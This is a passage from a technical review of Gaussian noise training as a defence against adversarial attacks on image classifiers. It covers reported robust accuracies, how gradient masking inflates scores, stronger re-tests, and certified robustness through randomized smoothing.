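| ImageNet | 0.4 | 78.3% | 65.2% | 13.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% | 11.2 |

The CIFAR-10 networks make hardly any errors on noisy copies of their training images, so training on more noise draws from the same images would help little. Much of what the networks have learned about how these images look under noise does not carry over to new images.

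On ImageNet, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks as the noise gets stronger. The network trained only on clean images has a gap of 15.6 points on clean images, and training with noise does not widen it. One likely reason is that ImageNet has over a million training images, too many for the network to memorize as completely as it memorizes CIFAR-10, and strong noise makes memorizing even harder. The ImageNet networks lose accuracy on both training and test images.

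The CIFAR-10 gap also affects resistance to attack. If the boundaries were flat and every image had the average error rate, the figures for σ = 0.15 would put the nearest error at a distance of 0.46 for training images and 0.11 for test images. These distances are rough because error rates vary a lot between images. They suggest that noise training moves errors away from training images to a distance near the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but that an attacker who starts from new images finds errors much closer.

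Ford and colleagues point out that adversarial training has a similar weakness. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has an adversarial accuracy close to 100% on its training images and about 46% on test images. Training on adversarial instead of random perturbations therefore does not solve the problem of generalizing to new images, though 46% at that budget is still far higher than the theory suggests noise training would achieve.

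### What noise changes inside the network

A network can become harder to attack by giving the correct class a larger lead or by making that lead less sensitive to the pixels. Let z_y be the score of the correct class and z_ȳ the score of a competing class. If both scores are linear near the image, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that makes them equal is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{z_y - z_{\bar y}}{\sum_i \left| \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_{\bar y}}{\partial x_i} \right|}$$

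Here xᵢ is the i-th pixel value. The numerator is the logit gap, where a logit is a class score before the network converts it to a probability. The denominator, the gradient gap, is the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients. It measures how fast the logit gap can shrink when every pixel changes by the same amount, each in its worst direction.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) measures both the logit gap and the gradient gap. Gaussian noise alone made the networks slightly but noticeably more robust, in line with earlier results by Kannan and colleagues. Most of the improvement came from a wider logit gap, while the gradient gap fell only slightly.

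In these measurements, the logit gap widened while the gradient gap shrank, so the estimated distance to the boundary increased. This differs somewhat from the simplest reading of the theory, in which noise works mainly by reducing gradients. Higher confidence alone would have widened both gaps by the same factor, without moving the boundary.

The same paper combines noise with label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Label smoothing alone lowered the gradient gap, but it also lowered the logit gap, and robustness fell very slightly. Combined with noise, it lowered the gradient gap dramatically, and measured robustness rose sharply. The paper claims a much larger gain in robustness for this combination than for noise alone, and that claim depends more on the quality of the attack.

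### Accuracies on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues report exact adversarial accuracies for an ImageNet ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) and attacked on clean images. They mainly wanted to check that training for ordinary image damage had not made the network easier to attack.

The ℓ∞ attack was PGD, with 200 steps of size 0.0001. The ℓ2 attack was DDN, which adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately, also with 200 steps. DDN shortens the perturbation when the network misclassifies the image and lengthens it otherwise, so it approaches the decision boundary. Doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200 made no significant difference with either attack, which suggests that 200 steps were enough.

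| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training improved accuracy by 8 points under the ℓ2 attack and by 10 under the ℓ∞ attack, without reducing accuracy on clean images. But the ℓ2 attack still made the noise-trained network misclassify about a third of the images it had classified correctly, and the ℓ∞ attack nearly two thirds. For the adversarially trained network, these figures were only about 4% and 3%.

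These budgets are tiny. An ℓ∞ change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the attacked picture in an ordinary image file, with 256 levels per value, would round it back to the original. The ℓ2 budget of 0.12, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by less than a tenth of a step. The training noise had an average length of 135, more than 1,000 times the ℓ2 budget.

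The customary ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, almost 16 times the 0.001 used in this test. At 0.001, the noise-trained network already misclassifies 63% of the images it had classified correctly. If each further 0.001 made it misclassify 63% of the remainder, about 3 in 10,000 of those images would still be classified correctly at half the customary budget. The true decline may be slower, because the images that survive small attacks tend to be the more robust ones. Even so, this estimate would have to be very wrong for noise training to give useful protection at 4/255.

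The noise-trained network may be the better choice against very small perturbations. It is almost 15 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network on clean images, but 9 points less accurate under the ℓ2 attack at a distance of 0.12. Interpolating between those figures puts the crossover at a distance of about 0.07. Adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy only if the attacker can make larger changes than that.

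The results also allow a rough comparison between resistance to noise and resistance to attack. Rusak and colleagues measured resistance to noise by drawing a random noise vector for each image and increasing its length until the network made an error. The median length at the first error was 39.0 for the ordinarily trained network and nearly twice as long, 74.8, for the noise-trained one.

The attack results imply a much smaller increase in the distance to the nearest error. The noise-trained network correctly classifies 49.0% of the test images under the ℓ2 attack at a distance of 0.12. Interpolation suggests that the ordinarily trained network does the same at 0.085 to 0.09, so the distance grew by only 30% to 40%. This agrees with the pattern Ford and colleagues found on other networks. A plausible explanation is that noise training mostly moves the parts of the boundary that random noise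 reaches, and the error nearest to the clean image is often somewhere else.

### Stronger noise, weaker attacks

Rusak and colleagues found larger gains on MNIST, again with σ = 0.5. Noise training raised accuracy from 73.2% to 89.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.5, and from 55.8% to 73.6% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1. Clean accuracy was 99.1% before and 99.3% after. Noise training cut errors under the ℓ2 attack by 60%, compared with 13% in the ImageNet test.

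This seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who found almost no benefit on the same digits. However, the networks differed, and so did the strength of the noise relative to the attack. Noise with standard deviation σ typically moves an image only about σ towards a flat boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues used a σ of 0.14 or 0.25, while their attack moved the image by up to 7.0 in ℓ2 distance, so the noise was at most about 4% as strong as the attack by this measure. Gu and Rigazio's noise was also about 4% as strong as the attack, with σ = 0.1 against an average perturbation of about 2.4.

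For the MNIST networks from Rusak and colleagues, σ was a third of the ℓ2 budget and nearly a fifth of the length of the longest perturbation the ℓ∞ budget allows. This noise was strong enough to occasionally expose errors at those distances during training, at least before the network learned to avoid them. The digits also stay recognizable under noise this strong because they are simple, high-contrast shapes. On ImageNet, σ was about four times the ℓ2 budget but the gain was smaller, so a high ratio of σ to the budget does not guarantee a large gain. The network also has to learn to classify very noisy pictures, which is much harder with 1,000 object classes than with ten digits.

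Even the MNIST attacks were fairly mild. The usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also uses to test defences. At 0.1, a third of that budget, the noise-trained network already misclassifies more than a quarter of the digits.

### Training between the average and the worst case

It is possible to train for something between the average loss of noise training and the maximum loss of adversarial training, for example by averaging the loss over only the worst fraction ρ of the random perturbations:

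$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) \;\middle|\; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) \ge t_\rho \,\right]$$

A fraction ρ of the perturbations of that image produce a loss above the threshold t_ρ. With ρ = 1, the condition excludes no perturbations, and the objective is ordinary noise training. As ρ approaches zero, only the most harmful perturbations count, and the objective approaches that of adversarial training. Another objective averages the q-th power of the loss and takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is again noise training, and as q grows the largest losses dominate.

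In one chapter, Robey tested probabilistically robust learning, which balances average-case and worst-case performance, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of photographed house numbers. The argument for this compromise is that guarding against every perturbation lowers accuracy on clean images, and that rare failures may be acceptable when nobody is looking for them. In another chapter, Robey varied a setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness for two networks on CIFAR-10. In both, the changes that raised adversarial accuracy lowered clean accuracy.

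As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with uniform noise of up to 0.25, which averages over the same set of perturbations that their attack could choose from. The network classified 9.6% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 82.1% for their adversarially trained network.

Using random sampling to move training from the average case towards the worst case gives surprisingly little protection against attack. The table shows how far different perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 move a CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary. It assumes a score that is linear in the pixels, with normally distributed weights.

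| Perturbation within the budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 distance moved towards the boundary |
|---|---|
| One random draw (standard deviation) | 0.018 |
| Worst of 100 random draws | 0.045 |
| Worst of 10,000 random draws | 0.070 |
| Worst of 1 million random draws | 0.088 |
| Attacker's choice | 1.39 |

Even the worst of a million random draws moves the image only 6% as far toward the decision boundary as an attacker can. A network could therefore withstand all but one in a million random perturbations of up to eight brightness steps and still fail against an attacker who changes every value by half a step. This estimate assumes a flat boundary, and real networks can do better or worse. But it shows why rarely failing on random noise does not make a network adversarially robust, and why adversarial training uses gradients to find perturbations instead of sampling many and keeping the worst.

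Rusak and colleagues tested another kind of compromise, which they call adversarial noise training. A small second network, the generator, turns normally distributed random numbers into noise of some other distribution. The generator learns to produce the noise that raises the classifier's loss the most, while the classifier learns to resist it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi} \left[ L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \right]$$

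Here φ stands for the generator's weights and p_φ for the distribution of its noise. In the main version, the generator treats every pixel independently and does not take the image as input. It can make many small changes or a few large ones, for example, but it cannot align them with the gradient for a particular image. Rusak and colleagues scaled the noise to a length of 135, the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% received noise from the current generator, and 20% received noise from earlier generators so that the classifier would not forget how to handle that noise.

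The method increased resistance to random noise. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose from 74.8 with ordinary noise training to 136.7. For noise from a newly trained generator, it rose from 31.8 to 95.4.

Training on the worst distribution of pixel changes instead of Gaussian noise hardly improved resistance to an attacker who can choose a separate pattern for each picture. The ImageNet network was 50.1% accurate at ℓ2 ε = 0.12 and 28.6% accurate at ℓ∞ ε = 0.001, only 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points above the network trained on Gaussian noise. On MNIST the gains were 1.2 and 2.7 points.

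## Large claimed gains and what stronger attacks found

Some studies have reported much larger gains from noise training than the modest ones measured with PGD attacks. Several of these larger gains were measured with attacks that were likely to miss errors within the perturbation budget. In the clearest case, a stronger attack cut a supposedly robust network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 70.6% to 5.0%.

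### Single-step and transferred attacks

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) argued that adversarial training protects a network only in the few directions used by the attack, while Gaussian noise covers many. They trained a small convolutional network on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

To measure robustness, they enlarged a perturbation from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in small increments until the prediction changed, then divided its size by the length of the image vector. This ratio averaged 0.202 for the ordinarily trained network and 0.440 for the noise-trained one. They do not say which data set these figures are for.

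This measurement gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. A single-step attack chooses its direction using only the slope of the loss at the clean image. If noise training bends the loss surface near the image, that direction can miss a nearby error, and the attack has to go further to find another one. If the reported accuracies have their usual meaning, the attack also failed on most of the images. An attack that may keep growing until the prediction changes should leave almost no image correctly classified, but Zantedeschi and colleagues report 52% accuracy without noise training and 74% with it.

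They also found that noise training reduced the average length of the loss gradient on MNIST from 0.061 to 0.024. This is consistent with the gradient penalty that Bishop derived, but the loss gradient can also shrink just because the classifier becomes more confident, without any change in its decision boundary.

Zantedeschi and colleagues also used transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and tries it on another. They made adversarial images with an undefended residual network and tested the small network on them. The table gives the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

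| Transferred attack | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 51.55% | 59.96% |
| Gaussian noise, then FGSM | 57.22% | 71.93% |
| DeepFool | 77.76% | 76.80% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.79% | 76.61% |

The largest gain came against an attack that uses part of its perturbation budget on Gaussian noise, which the network had trained on. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network they run on, so the result barely crosses that network's decision boundary and often fails to cross another's. Even the undefended network classified almost 78% of these images correctly, so the test is a poor measure of either network's robustness.

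A transferred attack tests only whether two networks share an error. On MNIST, the ordinarily trained network correctly classified 94% of the FGSM images made using the residual network's gradients, but only 74% of those made using its own. The difference is far larger when the direct attack uses PGD. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues trained MNIST networks using noise alone, again with σ = 0.3, and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The networks correctly classified about 79% of transferred FGSM images, but no more than about 3% of images from a 40-step PGD attack on their own gradients.

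### Noise combined with a penalty on class scores

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported a much larger gain under PGD itself. They added Gaussian noise to the training images and penalized large logits, or class scores. This method, called logit squeezing, minimizes

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \beta\,\|z(x+\delta)\|$$

where z is the vector of logits and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a variant, clean logit pairing, the penalty applies to the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen images.

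They attacked MNIST networks with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. Networks trained with noise alone were around 25% accurate under this attack, compared with 86.4% for noise with squeezing and 93.2% for adversarial training. On photographs of house numbers, noise with pairing reached 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. If these figures were right, a penalty that adds almost no computation could provide most of the benefit of adversarial training.

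Shafahi and colleagues made a stronger claim for CIFAR-10. With noise of σ ≈ 0.08 and a strong squeezing penalty, their network was 48.8% accurate under 20-step PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% and was about five points less accurate on clean images.

Further tests by Shafahi and colleagues weakened their claim. For a similar network trained with σ ≈ 0.12, accuracy fell from 49.7% after 20 attack steps to 42.4% after 100 and 40.9% after 1,000. Starting the 20-step attack from nine random points lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points. They report the two effects separately, so the results do not show their combined effect. They concede that the method is less robust than adversarial training, but point out that it has better clean accuracy and needs less computation.

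In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had already tried the combination on smaller networks. They searched over the attack's step size and number of steps, then repeated the best attack from many random starting points. They counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

| Data set and training | Default PGD | Longer and more steps | Many starting points as well |
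|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise and squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, noise and pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On MNIST, the strongest attack took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10, it took 400 steps from each of 100 starting points, with a budget of 16/255. That is twice the usual budget, which explains the low scores for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, squeezing scored 11 points higher than adversarial training under the default attack but lower under the strongest one.

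Kannan and colleagues never released their squeezing and pairing networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. Their squeezing network was not an exact copy, since it scored 70.6% on MNIST under the default attack and the original scored 86.4%. Their test also does not cover the larger CIFAR-10 networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained later. But the collapse in scores on both data sets makes it hard to trust any score for this method from a default PGD attack.

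### How gradient masking inflates the score

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that squeezing and pairing had covered the surface with small bumps. This form of gradient masking defeats PGD. The attack starts at a random point, soon reaches the top of a bump, where every direction leads down, and moves back and forth across the top for its remaining steps. The label is still correct when the steps run out, so the evaluation counts the image as robust even if a misclassified one lies elsewhere within the budget.

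The bumps can be tiny. Suppose the loss rises by 5 per unit of distance in some direction, with a ripple of amplitude 0.01 that repeats every 0.01 units. Over a distance of 0.3, the loss rises by 1.5, and the ripple barely affects that total. But the slope of the ripple reaches 2π × 0.01/0.01 ≈ 6.3, enough to reverse the overall slope at about a fifth of points. An attack with very short steps stops at the first crest, while one whose steps span several ripples lands on different parts of the ripple and goes uphill about four times in five.

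Extra starting points help because following the slope of the loss from some of them leads to an error. Even if only one start in 1,000 leads to an error, 10,000 runs are almost certain to find it. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual images, and for some images only a few runs raised the loss far enough to guarantee a wrong label.

Gradients can also vanish when a network is overconfident. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p)∇z, where p is the probability of the correct class and z here is its logit minus the other class's logit. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17, so the gradient is zero and the attack does not move from its starting point. An attack that minimizes z directly avoids the factor 1 − p. The choice of loss can matter a great deal even when gradients do not vanish completely.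 One CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with noise and heavy label smoothing was 46.8% accurate when PGD maximized the cross-entropy, but only 19.3% when it maximized a loss based on the logits.

Gradient masking can occur without noise in the training images. The main method in "Adversarial Logit Pairing" pairs each clean image with its adversarial version. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reports that PGD with enough steps also overcame this defence, and that the defended model's loss surface was bumpier than usual, with small gradients near the starting image.

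### Networks that keep the noise on at test time

Ordinary noise augmentation adds noise only during training, but some defences also add it during classification, so the same picture can get different scores on each run. Random Self-Ensemble, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues, adds noise before every convolutional layer and combines the predictions from several runs. *Parametric Noise Injection*, by He, Rakin and Fan, lists Random Self-Ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 40% under the PGD attack, and attributes such methods' gains mainly to the attacker's gradients being unreliable.

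Their own method adds Gaussian noise to the weights and learns the noise's strength separately for each layer. It also uses adversarial training. Without that training, the learned noise shrank to almost nothing and accuracy under PGD was zero. The table shows results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, under seven PGD steps with a budget of 8/255.

| Training and testing | Clean images | Under PGD |
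|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| With learned noise, noise on at test time | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| With learned noise, noise off at test time | 85.5% | 31.5% |

The noise seems to add almost seven points, but the same weights without noise are nearly eight points worse than adversarial training alone. The noise-free version was also worse at six of the seven network sizes He and colleagues tried. Either the noise protects the network during classification, or it mostly interferes with the attack.

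To tell these apart, an attack has to work against the average behaviour of the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a method called expectation over transformation, which rests on the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Here t is one random transformation of the input, such as a draw of noise. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the network several times at each step and averages the gradients.

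Without averaging gradients over several noise draws, PGD often moves pixels the wrong way, for example when the true gradient for a pixel value is a fifth as large as the standard deviation of the gradient from a single draw.

| Draws averaged per step | Chance of the right sign | Average progress per step, relative to the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 80 | 96% | 93% |

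He and colleagues did not report such an attack. They argued that if random gradients were the main protection, more PGD steps should eventually break the defence, whereas accuracy stopped falling after about 40 steps. But accuracy would stop falling whether or not random gradients were the main protection. With the single-draw gradient above, steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the pixel value moves back and forth indefinitely. Its average shift in the right direction settles at only 47% of the budget, however many steps the attack takes. With 80 draws per step, the average settles at about 99%.

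*Learn2Perturb* (2020), from a rival group, reports the missing test, in which three noisy defences on CIFAR-10 were attacked using PGD with gradients averaged over 80 draws. Accuracy was 48.65% for parametric noise injection, 51.19% for Adv-BNN (an adversarially trained network with random weights) and 53.34% for the paper's own method. Parametric noise injection therefore did not collapse as logit squeezing had. However, adversarial training alone could account for most of its accuracy, and these figures do not separate out the contribution of the noise.

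Other tests show that averaging the attack's gradients over several random draws can matter a lot. In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) placed a layer of learned Gaussian noise in front of the network and found the network less robust once the attack averaged its gradients. In *DRIFT* (2025), which describes another randomized defence, using 20 draws instead of 5 lowered accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, more than 6 of those points came from increasing the draws from 10 to 20, so 10 were not enough. Yet in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), using more than 10 draws brought no significant gain. The number needed depends on the defence, so testers have to keep raising it until accuracy stops falling.

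Randomness in a defence does not always hide the gradient. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), averaging gradients over random draws did not make PGD stronger, and the defence also withstood 1,000 steps and 10 random restarts.

Scoring a random classifier also requires averaging. An image near the boundary may get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next, so a single run can favour the attack or the defence by chance. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends judging the averaged prediction, and uses 150 draws for its own defence before counting an attack as successful.

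### Input noise compared with structured noise

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether the shape of the noise matters. They worked mainly with a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They recorded how attacks changed the activations of an inner layer, then added Gaussian noise to that layer with the same variances and correlations as those changes. They froze the weights up to that point, retrained the rest, and kept the noise on during testing.

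They compared this structured noise with independent noise of the same average variance in the same layer. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16, accuracy was 33% with structured noise, 4% with independent noise and 0% without noise. Their text also gives 55% at a budget of 0.166, but this matches what they report elsewhere for a budget of 0.10, so 33% is more credible.

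Gaussian noise on the input did much better than independent noise in the inner layer. With σ = 0.45 in training and testing, it did about as well as structured noise against weak and moderate attacks but worse against strong ones. Combining structured noise with input noise of σ = 0.25 worked better than either alone. Adversarial training gave the best protection, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for structured noise. Structured noise also beat independent noise in a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 when the best noise strength was used for each attack budget.

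These scores may be too high. Preble and colleagues do not say whether they computed the test attacks on the noisy network or on the original one, which would make them transferred attacks. They also do not describe averaging gradients over the noise, and if they used the noisy network with a single draw per step, its gradients were unreliable. The comparison between kinds of noise is also unreliable, because structured noise is strongest in the directions in which attacks move the activations, so it may disturb a single-draw gradient more than independent noise does.

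They also ran Square, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. The network with structured noise was 75% accurate against it, compared with 6% for the network without noise. Square uses no gradients, but it has to compare the network's output before and after each change, and noise makes a single comparison unreliable. A convincing test would average those outputs over repeated runs too.

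### Checks for a real gain

Athalye and colleagues proposed several warning signs of gradient masking, which He and colleagues used as a checklist. The table combines these signs with the checks from the re-tests above.

| Check | Sign that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with PGD at the same budget | The single step fools more images |
| Run transferred and gradient-free attacks | They fool more images than PGD does |
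| Try random perturbations within the budget | They find errors that PGD missed |
| Increase the budget | Accuracy does not fall, or never reaches zero |
| Vary the step size, the number of steps and the starting points | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Change the loss that the attack maximizes | Accuracy changes greatly |
| Average over more draws, if the network is random | Accuracy keeps falling |

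Some published results fail these checks. One of the label-smoothed CIFAR-10 networks from Shafahi and colleagues was 33.9% accurate under 20-step PGD but only 2.0% accurate under FGSM with the same budget. Unless the records contain a mistake, PGD missed adversarial examples that FGSM found in a single step, and the 33.9% is not a valid measure of robustness.

Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. Shafahi and colleagues confirmed that PGD reduced their squeezing network's accuracy to zero when it could change every pixel value by up to 255 brightness steps. But that limit lets an attacker replace the whole image. With a limit of 50 steps, more than six times the usual one, the network was still 14.5% accurate. That is better than guessing among ten classes, which suggests that PGD was still missing changes that would have caused errors.

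Gradient-free attacks can also overestimate robustness. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from the network's outputs at random nearby points. It reduced the accuracy of their MNIST squeezing network to 54.1%. This was well below the 70.6% under default PGD, which correctly suggested masking, but far above the 5.0% that PGD reached with better settings. Even 5.0% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and a lower bound would require a certificate.

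## Certified robustness from voting over noisy copies

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes a classifier's prediction. A large noise-trained network has no such proof when it runs once on a clean image. But one can build a classifier that does have one by running the same network on many noisy copies of the image and returning the class with the most votes. This method is called randomized smoothing. If f is the network and δ the noise, the voted classifier is

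$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\, f(x+\delta) = c \,\right]$$

The certificate applies to g and does not establish how easily an attacker can fool f. The earlier defences that add noise at test time have no such proof.

### Three bounds on the same vote

The first version came from research on privacy. A randomized computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer and averages the class scores over many runs. Suppose the noise ensures that a perturbation can multiply the probability of any output by at most eᵃ and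 then add at most b. The top class k keeps its lead if its average score s satisfies

$$s_k > e^{2a}\max_{i\neq k} s_i + (1+e^{a})\,b$$

The factor eᵃ appears twice because the perturbation may both lower the top score and raise the runner-up's. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work at ImageNet scale.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They calculated how much the distribution of votes has to change before another class can win, and compared this with how much a perturbation of a given length can change it. This gave a larger radius for the same votes.

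Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. If the top class has probability p under noise and all other classes share 1 − p, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. For the same values, the formula from Lecuyer and colleagues gives about 0.14, and the formula from Li and colleagues gives about 0.48.

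The proof looks for the worst possible network. Fix a perturbation of length r and consider every classifier that gives the top class a share p of the noisy copies. The one that loses the most votes when the image moves by r has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Its share after the move is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and one of length 0.5 can lower it to 63%. At length 0.58, the share can fall to 50%, and another class may win.

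The certified radius is therefore the distance at which a linear classifier with a 1% error rate in that noise would have its nearest error. For a single network, this distance is an estimate that assumes a flat boundary, but for the vote it is a guaranteed minimum, because no boundary shape makes the winning class's share of votes fall faster than a flat one does as the input moves. The proof needs no information about the network's architecture, a property that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls model-agnostic. The guarantee still holds if the noisy pixels are clipped, because clipping can be treated as the network's first step.

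### Sampling, counting and abstaining

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run the network on each and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, one that is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
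4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius, with the bound in place of p. Otherwise abstain.

The first draw is kept separate because the class that wins a sample tends to have a larger share of the votes in that sample than its true probability. Reusing the sample would therefore make the bound too optimistic.

Suppose 99% of the copies vote for the candidate at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the bound is 98.9% and the radius is 0.57, close to the ideal 0.58. The radius falls to 0.49 with 1,000 copies and to 0.34 with 100.

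The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the bound is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Reaching 4σ would take about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million. In practice, certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise.

Setting the runner-up's share to 1 − p is a simplification. The full theorem gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share. If p is 0.6, q is 0.1 and σ is 0.25, the full formula gives R = 0.19 and the simplified one gives 0.06. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining votes usually go to a single class, so the simplification tends to reduce R only slightly.

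### Why the network still needs noise training

The theorem holds for any base network, but the certificate is useless if the network mislabels noisy images. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 14, into a region that contains no ordinary training images.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares voting on CIFAR-10 by networks trained with and without noise. The figures here are for Laplace noise, which has more very small and very large values than Gaussian noise, and for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At a radius of 0.5, Lecuyer and colleagues' method certified 55.7% of the test images with noise training and 10.6% without it. A network that gave every noisy image the same label would score 10%. The numbers would differ for Gaussian noise and ℓ2, but there is little reason to expect training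 without noise to do much better in that case.

Noise training suits this purpose well because it comes close to maximizing the vote share directly. Let p_y be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[p_y(x+\delta)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\log p_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the noise training loss, and the average on the left is a smooth approximation of the share of correct votes. Lowering the training loss therefore raises a lower bound on approximately the quantity that determines the certified radius. It affects the distance from a clean image to the single network's nearest error much less directly.

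Cohen and colleagues also varied the training noise while keeping the voting noise at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and training with too little noise seemed to lower it more than training with too much.

Li and colleagues instead used stability training, which adds a penalty when the network's predictions for a clean image and its noisy copy differ. They noted that others had found training for noise tolerance ineffective as a defence on its own, and that their method also depends on adding noise during testing.

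### Certified accuracies

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small sampling error, it is a lower bound on accuracy under any ℓ2 attack of size r. Cohen and colleagues used a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with the same σ in training and voting.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
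|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The r = 0 column shows the accuracy of the vote on clean images. The zeros occur where r exceeds the limit of 3.81σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

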